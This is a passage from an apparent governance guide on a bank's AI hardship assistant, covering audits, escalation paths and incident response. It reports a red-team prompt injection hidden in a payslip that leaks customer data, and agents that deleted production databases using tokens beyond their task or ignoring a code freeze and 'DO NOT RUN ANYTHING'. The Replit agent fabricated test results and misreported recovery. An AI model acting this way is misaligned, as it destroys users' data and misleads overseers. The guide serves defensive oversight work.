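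Reweighting the existing cases takes less work. Suppose staff approved 60% of the bank's original 4,000 cases, but only 80 of the 200 from customers over 70. At the overall rate, they would have approved 120 of those 200, so the bank could give each approved case in this group a weight of 120 ÷ 80, or 1.5, and each of the 120 refused cases a weight of 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67. This method assumes that both age groups deserved the same approval rate, and it doesn't correct any wrong labels.

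Lowering the cut-off for older customers is quicker still. To reduce wrongful refusals in this group from 154 to 70, the assistant would have to approve 84 more people who qualify. If three in four of those just below the cut-off qualify, it would approve 112 more people, including 28 who do not. Wrong approvals would rise from 6.7% to 13% of all approvals for older customers. The bank would also need legal advice first, because a separate cut-off treats people differently based on their age.

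The bank should test whichever remedy it chooses on new applications before relying on it, and should check how it affects groups it was not meant to help. Staff should make the actual decisions during the trial. The bank should also measure how fairly staff decide without the assistant, because otherwise it won't know whether withdrawing the assistant would help older customers.

### How access affects an auditor's results

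An outside auditor may have to work with whatever data the organisation agrees to share. In *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), researchers simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether people on parole would reoffend and the other predicting who had public health insurance. They compared three levels of access:

- totals for each group, such as the number of people the model wrongly flagged
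- individual records with the model's predictions
- individual records without predictions, so that the auditor has to build a copy of the model

Small samples of individual records often misled the auditor. In one test, the true gap between Black and White people was 7 percentage points. With 1,000 records, more than 10% of samples pointed to bias against the wrong group, and with 500 records, 25% did. Removing unimportant fields to protect privacy did little harm, but running the model without one important field could give misleading results.

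Group totals were generally accurate, even after the researchers added random noise to protect individuals. An auditor may therefore learn more from totals based on every case than from a few hundred full records, but has to trust whoever calculated the totals. Lighthouse Reports accepted this arrangement in Amsterdam because data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city ran the tests and returned the totals, but it couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

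The simulations made the auditor's job easier than it usually is, because the data included each person's race and the correct outcome. The bank's records might contain neither. The bank could let an outside auditor choose which files to review and examine the full records on its premises, with names removed.

### Changing a model after the audit

A company could also pass an audit with one model and then use another. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much worse the second model could be if it gave the same answers as the first on every case the auditor had checked. However well the auditor chooses those cases, the company can widen the gap in approval rates by at least:

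> (N − B) ÷ s

Here N is the number of decisions that the company could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number of cases the auditor checks, and s is the size of the larger group. At the bank, N is 910, the sum of the 700 younger customers refused and the 210 older customers approved. If the auditor checks 500 of the 2,000 cases, all of them among the 910, the gap could grow by (910 − 500) ÷ 1,000, or 41 percentage points, from 9 to 50. If the auditor picked the 500 at random, they would probably include only about 228 of the 910, and the gap could grow by 68 points.

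This worst case assumes that the company wants to discriminate and can build a model that behaves well on exactly the audited cases. When the researchers tried it with ordinary models on public datasets, the gap grew by less than the theory allows. Larger audits left less room for manipulation but did not eliminate it. The study offers no evidence that companies do this. A model can also change after an audit for innocent reasons, such as a provider's routine update.

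Checking more cases before release takes a lot of work, since the bank's auditor would need to cover all 910 to reduce the figure to zero. Checking that the audited model is the one in use takes less work. The auditor can record a digital fingerprint of the model's files and compare it with that of the live version, if the provider allows access to the files. The auditor can also return without warning, draw a fresh sample of decisions from the live logs and calculate the same measures again.

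## Designing the escalation path

If an auditor finds that the bank's live model isn't the one that passed the audit, they need to know whom to tell, how quickly that person must act, and what happens if that person doesn't. An escalation path settles these questions in advance. It begins with triggers, the stated conditions that send a finding or incident up the path. "Report serious problems promptly" is a poor trigger because staff can disagree about what is serious or prompt. "Phone the duty risk officer within 15 minutes if a reply contains another customer's data" leaves much less room for argument.

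### A path for the hardship assistant

The bank's escalation path has to accept reports of problems from red teams, data audits, live monitoring, staff, customers and the assistant itself. In the version below, the duty risk officer is a member of the risk function who is on call at all hours.

| Trigger | Severity | First owner | Time limit | Stop authority | Whom to tell | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
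| Red team: two testers get another customer's data | Critical | Head of hardship lending | Restrict within 1 hour, choose a remedy within 24 | Duty risk officer | Chief risk officer, privacy staff, provider | Letter, reply, tool log, model version |
| Live monitoring: nobody has opened a letter about suicide after 60 minutes | Critical | Hardship duty manager | Contact the customer at once, decide on a pause within 1 hour | Duty risk officer | Chief risk officer | Letter, delivery and opening times |
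| Data audit: a group's representation ratio is below 0.8 | Moderate, or important if the group also gets worse decisions | Head of hardship lending | Plan in 10 working days, repair in 60 days | Chief risk officer | Risk function | Counts, comparison population, dataset version |
| Complaints: 34 or more in a week | Important until explained | Complaints manager | Read them all within 2 working days | Duty risk officer | Head of hardship lending, risk function | Complaints, decisions, weekly totals |
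| Staff: an employee reports a broken rule | Important until graded | Risk function | Reply in 1 working day, grade in 5 | Duty risk officer | Internal audit, if a manager is involved | Report, with the employee's name stored separately |
| Customer: one person disputes a decision | Moderate until reviewed | Complaints team | New decision by a person in 5 working days | Duty risk officer | The customer | Both decisions and the reasons |
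| Assistant: it asks for a human decision | Low, unless the customer is in distress | Hardship caseworker | 4 hours, with the action on hold | Caseworker for that action, duty risk officer for the assistant | The customer, if there is a delay | Question, documents shown, answer |

If the first owner misses a deadline, software should alert the next person up. Otherwise a critical finding could sit unread while its owner is on holiday.

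The head of hardship lending has to repair most faults because that person controls the developers and the budget, but someone with no lending targets has the authority to stop the assistant. One person should be enough to pause it, but restarting it after a critical finding should require the chief risk officer's approval and a retest by someone other than the developer.

Pausing the assistant can also do harm. The bank receives about 10,000 letters a month, or 2,300 a week. If each takes a person 15 minutes, staff need 575 hours a week to replace the assistant, which is about 16 full-time jobs. Without the extra staff, a letter about suicide might wait longer during a pause than it did before. The duty risk officer therefore also needs options short of a full pause, such as refusing attachments, turning off the fee-waiver tool, or sending one group's letters to staff.

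The officer should save a copy of the assistant's logs, instructions and documents before anyone starts a repair, because the repair may erase the evidence of how many customers the fault affected.

### When the assistant asks for a decision

People can't approve every step when an agent carries out long chains of actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends requiring human approval at points chosen by an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing those requirements only as the agent proves reliable. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, lists situations in which an agent should stop, narrow its action or escalate, including missing authority, conflicting sources, unclear policy and incomplete audit evidence. The bank's assistant would face conflicting sources if it found both last year's fee policy and this year's.

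Software can force the assistant to ask before it waives more than $200. In other cases, the assistant has to recognise that it may be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a rule for when an agent should act alone:

> act if the chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of a human review ÷ cost of a wrong decision)

Suppose a review costs the bank $5 in staff time and a wrong decision costs $50, counting the harm to the customer. The assistant should act alone only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. If it overestimates its accuracy by 15 percentage points, it will make some decisions alone with only a 75% chance of being right. Each of those decisions has an expected cost of $12.50, compared with $5 for a review.

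DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, including loan approvals. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether it would act or escalate. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to do either at about 53% accuracy, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%. Across all eight models, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of comparisons. Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and escalating from 65% to 87%.

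Newer models have overtaken the ones in the study, and the study counted a loan prediction as correct if it matched the lender's past decision, which may itself have been unfair. But neither a model's size nor its design predicted when it would escalate, so the bank should test its own assistant on cases that staff have carefully reviewed. It should count how many of the assistant's wrong decisions the assistant would have passed to a person, and repeat the test when the provider changes the model.

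An assistant that asks too often causes a different problem. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less well when approval requests are too frequent or rushed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that questions also compete for the same person's attention. A question that an agent could have answered itself may therefore delay one that needs a person. The paper studies agents that keep looking for an answer while they wait and withdraw the question if they find one. The bank should also have a separate queue for cases involving distress, so that a letter about suicide never waits behind a query about a payslip.

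Each request should show the caseworker the letter and the documents that conflict. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends feeding the results of human reviews back into the test set, which would let the bank check whether a later version handles the same case properly.

### From discovery to decision

At 10:40 on day 10 of the exercise, a tester discovers that the payslip with hidden text gets the assistant to reveal another invented customer's balance. A second tester repeats the result at 11:15, which sets off the trigger, and the first tester phones the duty risk officer. The live assistant uses the same file-lookup tool as the test copy, so at 11:30 the officer stops it from accepting attachments.

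The risk function rates the finding critical, and the head of hardship lending becomes responsible for fixing it. That afternoon, security staff search the live logs for customers who may already have used the trick. If they find one, the bank also has an incident, which it may have to report to the authorities.

The next morning, the head of hardship lending and the chief risk officer decide to leave attachments off and change the tool so that it opens only the letter writer's own file. They keep the rest of the assistant running because the known route is closed while attachments are off. Developers finish the change on day 25. Testers then make 300 attempts with the payslip and variations on it, and none works.

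That result is still consistent with a leak rate of about 1%, so the testers also send requests for other customers' files directly to the tool, which rejects them all. On day 32 the chief risk officer allows attachments again and asks security staff to review any rejected requests daily.

The data audit found a representation ratio of 0.42 for customers over 70, and this finding takes longer to handle. Nobody has yet shown that the assistant treats these customers worse, so the risk function rates the gap as moderate. Staff take over their letters while the head of hardship lending asks the telephone team for 318 more cases.

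By day 60 the team has supplied only 200. Customers over 70 now account for 400 of 4,200 cases, or 9.5% instead of 12%. The ratio is 0.79, just below the bank's limit of 0.8, but the head of hardship lending asks to return these customers to the assistant.

The risk function asks for a test on new cases before it answers. If the assistant wrongly refuses older customers more often than others, the bank should combine the two findings and raise their grade to "important", because the same shortage of examples may have caused both. If the test shows no such difference, the chief risk officer could accept the remaining gap for 90 days while the telephone team finds the other 118 cases.

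### Accepting a risk without fixing it

An organisation can't repair everything at once, so the path should state who may leave a fault in place and for how long. The bank might use these limits:

| Severity | Who may accept the risk | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Nobody, so the affected function stays off | None |
| Important | The risk committee | 30 days |
| Moderate | The chief risk officer | 90 days |
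| Low | The head of hardship lending, if the risk function agrees | One year |

Whoever signs to accept a problem for a set period should see an estimate of the harm it will cause in that time. The assistant quotes last year's late fee to about 2,000 customers a month, so accepting the error for 90 days means about 6,000 wrong letters. A busy manager might sign for "an outdated document" without much thought, but would probably hesitate to accept 6,000 wrong letters when somebody could delete the document that afternoon.

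When a risk acceptance expires, the affected function should switch off or pass to staff unless somebody renews the acceptance. Each renewal should go to a more senior person. Otherwise, four 90-day acceptances will add up to about a year, even though nobody decided to accept the risk for that long. The acceptance should also end early if the provider changes the model or another incident has the same cause.

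NIST suggests that senior leaders set the overall limits by declaring how much risk the organisation will tolerate. It also suggests a policy for retiring systems early when their risks are too great for the organisation to reasonably reduce.

### Testing escalation rules on real incidents

A path can look complete on paper and still miss the incidents it exists to catch. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for such gaps by writing a set of rules and applying it to real events. Their framework decides when an AI incident needs an international response. They considered 27 factors from AI regulation and from fields such as public health and finance, and settled on eight criteria:

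1. AI causation. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Scope. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Immediate escalation. Did an AI system help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the incident goes straight up, even if nobody has yet come to harm.
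4. Pattern. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors judge them together.
5. Harm. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Spread. Do countries have to cooperate to contain it?
7. Irreversibility. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss. Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

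There are three possible results. "Escalate" means that countries should coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. The researchers walked through ten incidents, asking which criterion would have caught each one and what evidence people had at the time:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
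| Users of the Grok chatbot created sexualised images of people without consent, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Security researchers reached an exposed database of Moltbook, an agent platform, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| About 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
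| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot, with no confirmed use of AI | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn the authorities about a user's violent conversations before that user carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI to write fake news | Escalate |
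| A pro-Kremlin network of over 280 websites planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as the espionage. The Grok images and the psychological harm were harder, because few individual images or conversations would have seemed severe enough to escalate. They were escalated only after being grouped under criterion 4. Even then, both cases scored 3 in several categories of harm but did not reach level 4 in any. The framework has no rule for combining scores, so the decision to escalate them seems to have rested partly on judgement.

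The researchers wrote the rules, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, and acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. Testing the rules on ten incidents can reveal weak points but can't show how often the rules would fail.

The study identifies four design faults that hide incidents, and a company can make all of them:

1. Waiting for confirmed harm. Under California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. At the bank, the equivalent would be to wait for a customer to lose money before treating a leaked file as serious.
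2. Judging every incident alone. Forty customers might each receive a slightly unaffordable repayment plan, and forty caseworkers might each correct one and move on. The bank needs someone to look for shared causes.
3. Using conditions that nobody can test in time. The EU AI Act refers to infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights, which staff would struggle to assess during an emergency. SB 53 has clear numbers, but they are so high (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) that many serious incidents fall below them. The researchers prefer the approach of DORA, an EU law on technology failures in finance, whose thresholds include 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.
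4. Treating a continuing harm as a single event. When mild harm occurs every day, a rule that escalates any harm is always sounding, and one that waits for a distinct event never does.

Parts of the framework don't suit a company. The bank can replace the question about borders with one about spread, such as whether its mortgage chatbot uses the same faulty tool. Level 4 harm is far too high a threshold for telling a manager. The first criterion could also do damage inside a company, because it excludes cases in which AI gave a warning and people failed to pass it on. If the assistant correctly flags a letter about suicide and nobody opens it, AI didn't cause the failure, but the bank still has to escalate the failure.

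Gomez and colleagues also argue that a trigger works only if people have agreed what it means and somebody holds the necessary data. The bank's trigger for unopened letters depends on a definition of distress and on an inbox that records when a person opens each letter. If the inbox records only delivery, the trigger can't work. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend walking through realistic incidents to find conditions that staff can't measure, then choosing substitutes that they can.

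### Setting an alarm for complaints

For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend a tolerance, a preset limit on how often a harm may occur before somebody must escalate it. Financial firms already monitor fraud losses this way. An abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm triggers the alarm.

Suppose the assistant makes 5,000 decisions a week, a little over two for each letter, and normally receives 4 complaints per 1,000 decisions. The bank should expect 20 complaints a week. If complaints are independent of each other, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count usually varies, is about the square root of 20. An alarm three standard deviations above the normal level is at:

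> 20 + 3 × √20 ≈ 33.4

The alarm therefore sounds at 34 complaints. A lower alarm would catch more problems but also waste more time:

| Alarm level | False alarms | Chance of sounding in a week if complaints rise to 6 per 1,000 | If they rise to 8 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 (two standard deviations) | About two a year | 60% | 97% |
| 34 (three standard deviations) | About one every seven years | 26% | 85% |

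With the alarm set at 34 complaints a week, the bank would probably notice a doubling of complaints within a week or two. If complaints rose by half, the alarm would have about a 9% chance of staying silent for eight weeks. The bank could lower the threshold to 29, since reading 29 complaints twice a year because of a false alarm takes little effort. It could also add a second alarm at 107 complaints over four weeks, compared with an expected 80. If complaints rose by half, that alarm would have about an 89% chance of sounding after four weeks.

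An alarm based on total complaints can miss harm to a small group. Customers over 70 account for about 600 of the 5,000 decisions, so the bank should expect 2.4 complaints a week from them. If their complaints quadrupled, the overall count would rise only to about 27, and the alarm at 34 would have a 12% chance of sounding each week. A separate alarm at eight complaints from this group would have a 74% chance of sounding.

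Setting a separate alarm for every group would soon produce many false alarms. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that checks many groups as reports arrive and corrects for the number of comparisons. In records of mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the test identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data researchers had originally needed.

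Any such method depends on customers complaining. A customer who doesn't know that the assistant wrongly refused a waiver has no reason to complain, and someone in severe distress may not have the energy. The bank should also have staff check a random sample of decisions each week.

The bank should also question the normal level, since twenty complaints a week may be usual only because the assistant has always treated some people badly. If the bank recalculates that level from recent weeks, a slow rise may never set off the alarm. The bank should instead fix the normal rate per 1,000 decisions for a year, adjust the expected count for each week's volume, and require the risk committee's approval for any increase in the rate. Any severe harm, such as a single leaked bank statement, should be escalated even if the week's count is normal.

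### How Microsoft organises escalation

Microsoft has written incident playbooks on 13 topics so that its security, product and legal staff follow the same process. It rehearses them through drills and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. The company doesn't publish the playbooks' time limits or say who can stop a product.

In 2025 Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions about possible problems, of which more than 600, about one in 18, became full AI safety or security cases. Passing every report to senior people would soon overwhelm them, so the bank needs trained staff to sort reports first. These staff should also reread a sample of the reports they reject, because a mistake at this stage can keep a serious problem from reaching anyone above them.

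Microsoft's president and chief technology officer lead an oversight council of senior executives from across the company, which meets every quarter. The company's responsible AI leaders also report regularly to a board committee. Such bodies can change policy and ask why a repair is late. For urgent cases, Microsoft's rules for deploying other companies' AI applications require a way to override or halt the application, and training for the people who supervise it.

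The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* lists what a response plan could settle before launch, including who is on the response team, which decisions each member makes, how much software may decide alone, and whether the plan is binding. Whether it is binding matters most when a pause is expensive. If the head of hardship lending can overrule the duty risk officer, the officer doesn't really have the authority to stop the system.

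### Getting people to use the path

Staff who know the escalation path may still avoid it. A caseworker who suspects that the assistant shortchanges older customers may worry about annoying the head of hardship lending, who writes the caseworker's annual review. The risk function should therefore receive staff reports directly. The product team can comment on a report but shouldn't be able to grade or close it.

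The bank also needs a route around a manager with a conflict of interest. Nobody should handle a report about their own conduct or accept a risk they stand to gain from. Reports about the head of hardship lending could go to the chief risk officer, and reports about the chief risk officer to the head of internal audit, who can take them to the board's audit committee. The reporting form should include these routes so that a nervous employee doesn't have to work out whom to trust.

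NIST recommends protecting insiders who report serious problems with AI. The OECD recommends a complaint or whistleblower procedure for staff, and a company can use one it already has. Microsoft recently revised its whistleblower policy, partly to cover concerns about AI, but in its account it doesn't say how many employees have used the policy or what happened to them afterwards.

A policy against retaliation is hard to enforce, because a manager can punish someone with dull work or a mediocre review. For a year after someone reports a problem, the bank could have its personnel department check that person's pay, reviews and duties. The bank could also accept anonymous reports through a system that lets investigators send questions back. The same protections should cover contractors and outside testers, who may fear losing their next contract. The bank should tell everyone who reports a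 problem what it decided and why, since people who hear nothing may not bother to report the next one.

Finally, the bank has to rehearse the escalation path. Both NIST and Microsoft treat rehearsal as part of preparing for incidents, and a tabletop exercise is a cheap way to start. It won't reveal a wrong phone number or a broken switch, so the bank should also run live drills. It might repeat the red team's Friday-evening test with a letter about suicide while the usual duty manager is on leave. It could record when the duty risk officer answered and how long it took to pause the assistant. During the drill, staff should check what happens to fee waivers that the assistant has approved but not yet paid, because an agent may finish the tasks in its queue after somebody has switched it off.

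## Responding when a deployed system breaks a rule

Suppose the bank's hardship assistant has been running for some months when a woman phones to say that her former husband has just turned up at her new home. He had written to the bank about a loan they still share, and the assistant's reply included her address. The developers had repaired the file-lookup tool so that it would open only the letter writer's own file. It did so here, but the file on a joint loan holds both borrowers' details.

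Under the escalation path, this call goes to the duty risk officer. The bank then has to confirm what happened, contain it, preserve the evidence, find out who else it affected, notify people, repair the fault, retest the assistant and decide whether to restart it.

### The response in order

The officer can contain the problem before it is fully confirmed. The assistant receives about 14 letters an hour, and only some concern joint loans, so sending those to staff for an hour does very little harm if the caller is mistaken. The officer does this at 9:35, and at 9:50 the complaints manager finds the reply in the logs, with the address in its second paragraph.

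Before anyone tries to fix anything, the officer saves the logs, the assistant's instructions and the loan file as it stood that morning. The bank also asks the provider to keep its records of both versions of the model, because the provider updated it on Monday.

Next, software searches all 1,900 replies the assistant has sent about joint loans. It finds the other borrower's address in 11 of them, nine sent since Monday. The update evidently made the fault worse, but the two earlier leaks show that going back to the old model wouldn't have fixed it.

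The search could miss an address that the assistant shortened or misspelt. If staff read 300 of the other replies at random and find no leak, the unread replies could still contain about 17. That is too many when each could put someone in danger. Reading all 1,900 at two minutes each takes 63 hours, so eight people can finish in a day.

The bank phones the other ten people that afternoon, because a standard letter a week later would meet few of their needs. Before each call, it checks that the person doesn't share the number with the other borrower. It then asks whether they are safe and what help they need.

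Developers repair the system by removing the other borrower's contact details from the file before the model receives it. A tester who didn't write the repair then sends invented copies of the 11 letters, 20 times each, to both the saved version and the repaired one. If neither version leaks contact details, the tester hasn't reproduced the fault, and the repaired version's clean result proves little. The tester also checks whether the model's input still contains the other borrower's details, because the model can't reveal details it doesn't receive.

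The chief risk officer decides whether to restart. The system could resume answering letters about joint loans in stages, starting with one letter in ten, and staff could read every reply before it goes out.

### When an agent has already acted

The bank can't recall a letter that someone has read. Agents make such irreversible mistakes more common because they can complete many actions before anyone sees an alert. If a fault made the assistant waive a $200 fee every second and staff took 15 minutes to stop it, the bank would lose $180,000. If the payment software allowed only 50 waivers an hour, the loss would be $10,000. Holding each waiver for a day before it takes effect would let staff cancel them all.

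Responders should stop an agent by cutting off its access to tools, because a typed order to stop is only another instruction to the model. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, in which a user of the coding tool Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" but the agent ran more commands. Responders also have to cancel tasks that the agent has queued or passed to other systems.

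The organisation then needs a list of everything the system did, with a way to reverse each action. Some reversals would do more harm than good. If a bank has told a customer in distress that it has waived a fee, the bank should probably let the customer keep the money.

### The nine-second deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing changes. According to PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent had a problem with its login details. It then found an access token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file.

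PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, which hosted its data. In nine seconds, the agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database, along with the backups on that volume.

| Moment | What could have triggered escalation | Who could have stopped the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The login details don't match | A login problem that the task's instructions don't cover | Cursor or PocketOS, by making the agent wait for a person |
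| The agent finds another token | Use of a token that doesn't belong to the task | PocketOS, by storing the token elsewhere, or Railway, by making a narrower one easier to choose |
| The agent sends the delete command | Any request to delete live data | Railway, by requiring a person's approval or delaying the deletion |
| The database is gone | Loss of the live service | Nobody, though Railway might recover the data |

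Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes by posting publicly on X. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

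The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says Railway recovered the database and PocketOS has all its data back.

The two companies disagree about the causes. Crane says customers couldn't limit what a Railway token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab also says that Railway keeps separate off-site backups, and that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Neither account is neutral, because Crane had consulted lawyers and Railway was defending its product. But the two companies agree that the token had full access and that the command took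 effect at once.

Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announces the same delay for commands sent by software. This is a good fix for accidental deletion if somebody notices within two days. It wouldn't stop an agent from using a powerful token to do other damage.

A deployer can prepare for the rest itself. The bank should have an emergency number for each provider in its contracts, so that it never has to rely on a post on X to reach one. It should also practise restoring its backups, so that it would discover a three-month gap before it needed them.

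### The Replit deletion

In a similar incident in July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin's company, SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant nothing should change. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry adds that the agent fabricated test results.

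An attempt to change the live database during a freeze would have been an easy trigger to define. But Lemkin could impose the freeze only by typing it into the conversation, while Replit could have enforced it in software. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, afterwards announced repairs that included automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act (Fortune, 2025).

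The agent told Lemkin that the recovery function wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. Responders who believed the agent might have given up, or spent days rebuilding records they could have recovered.

This is also a reason to be sceptical of the written "confession" that Crane obtained from the PocketOS agent, which listed the rules it had broken. When someone asks a model why it did something, it generates a plausible explanation, which may not match the process that led to the action. The record of commands is much better evidence because it shows which token the agent used and what it deleted.

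### Air Canada's misleading chatbot

A deployed system can break a rule by giving a customer wrong information, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia described in its 2024 decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. But Air Canada's policy, on a page linked from the reply, didn't allow claims after travel.

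Moffatt bought tickets and claimed the reduction, but the airline refused. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot. An employee conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot.

Air Canada should have acted as soon as its employee confirmed the fault. Someone with authority over the chatbot could have withdrawn the answer that day, searched for other customers who had received it, and paid Moffatt. Instead, the airline contested his claim, arguing that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

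### How prepared organisations are

In an October 2026 study by BSI, the British standards body, 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year. BSI's companion report, *Human by Design* (2026), repeats the figure and adds that 38% have a programme for governing AI. The 75% probably comes from BSI's poll of 1,287 business leaders in nine markets and seven sectors. The figure depends on what leaders count as a failure and which failures they hear about.

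In 2025, 29% of businesses had a process for managing AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis*. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) attributes to BSI a finding that 47% have a formal process for this, but that figure is doubtful. BSI's own account of its 2025 research (BSI, 2026) gives 47% as the share of leaders who said that formal processes controlled their use of AI, so Mills may have confused the two measures.

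The professional association ISACA asked 681 people in Europe who work in fields such as security and audit how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident. Of these, 59% didn't know, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour. 42% were confident that they could investigate a serious AI failure and explain it to leaders or regulators, according to Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down*.

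*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organisations have never rehearsed their response to an AI security incident and only 3% have mature written procedures. About one German company in ten has a process specifically for such incidents, according to a Forsa survey reported in *Firmen zumeist nicht speziell für KI-Angriffe gewappnet* (2026). Some of the others may rely on their ordinary security procedures, which could cover a stolen password but probably not an assistant that refuses too many pensioners.

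Large companies seem to tell their leaders about AI incidents. In an IBM-commissioned survey of 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe and the Gulf, 80% had seen an AI incident reach the board or senior leadership in the past year (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). Of those organisations, 40% changed their AI policy or framework as a result. The rest may still have responded, because some incidents need a technical repair and no new policy.

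The same survey suggests that boards have assigned responsibility only in general terms. 최 (2026), in *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%*, reports that 98% of executives said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when asked who should answer for harm caused by an agent, only 17% chose the chief information or technology officer, the most common answer. And 29% said they needed the authority to stop agents immediately across the whole company.

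### Which outsiders the bank must tell

The leak of addresses is a personal data breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The bank became aware of it at 9:50 on Wednesday, so it has 72 hours, until 9:50 on Saturday, to tell the data protection authority. It can send the facts it has and add more later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. The bank should check whether that change has taken effect before relying on it.

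| Rule | Who must tell whom | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the data tells the data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | Now |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The same organisation tells the people affected, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay | Now |
| DORA | Financial firms tell their regulator about major technology incidents | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | Now |
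| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer of a high-risk system tells the provider, then the authorities | Immediately for a serious incident | December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system tells the market surveillance authority | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for the widest or most disruptive incidents | In practice, the same date |

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they follow the provider's instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. If a deployer can't reach the provider after a serious incident, it must report the incident itself under Article 73.

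Under Article 73, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider, or sometimes the deployer, learns of a serious incident. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, even if the deadline is days away. It then investigates, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The bank would be both provider and deployer of its assistant, so it should plan for both articles. Where other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties, Article 73 requires extra reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, which could reduce the number of incidents a bank must report under it.

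Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The leak might count as such a breach, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The escalation path should route that question to the bank's lawyers while others continue the response.

Employees may also report a broken rule to outsiders when their organisation won't. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires organisations with 50 or more workers to run a confidential reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally say within three months what they have done about it. A worker can also go straight to the authorities. If the worker is later dismissed or denied a promotion, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. This protection also covers contractors.

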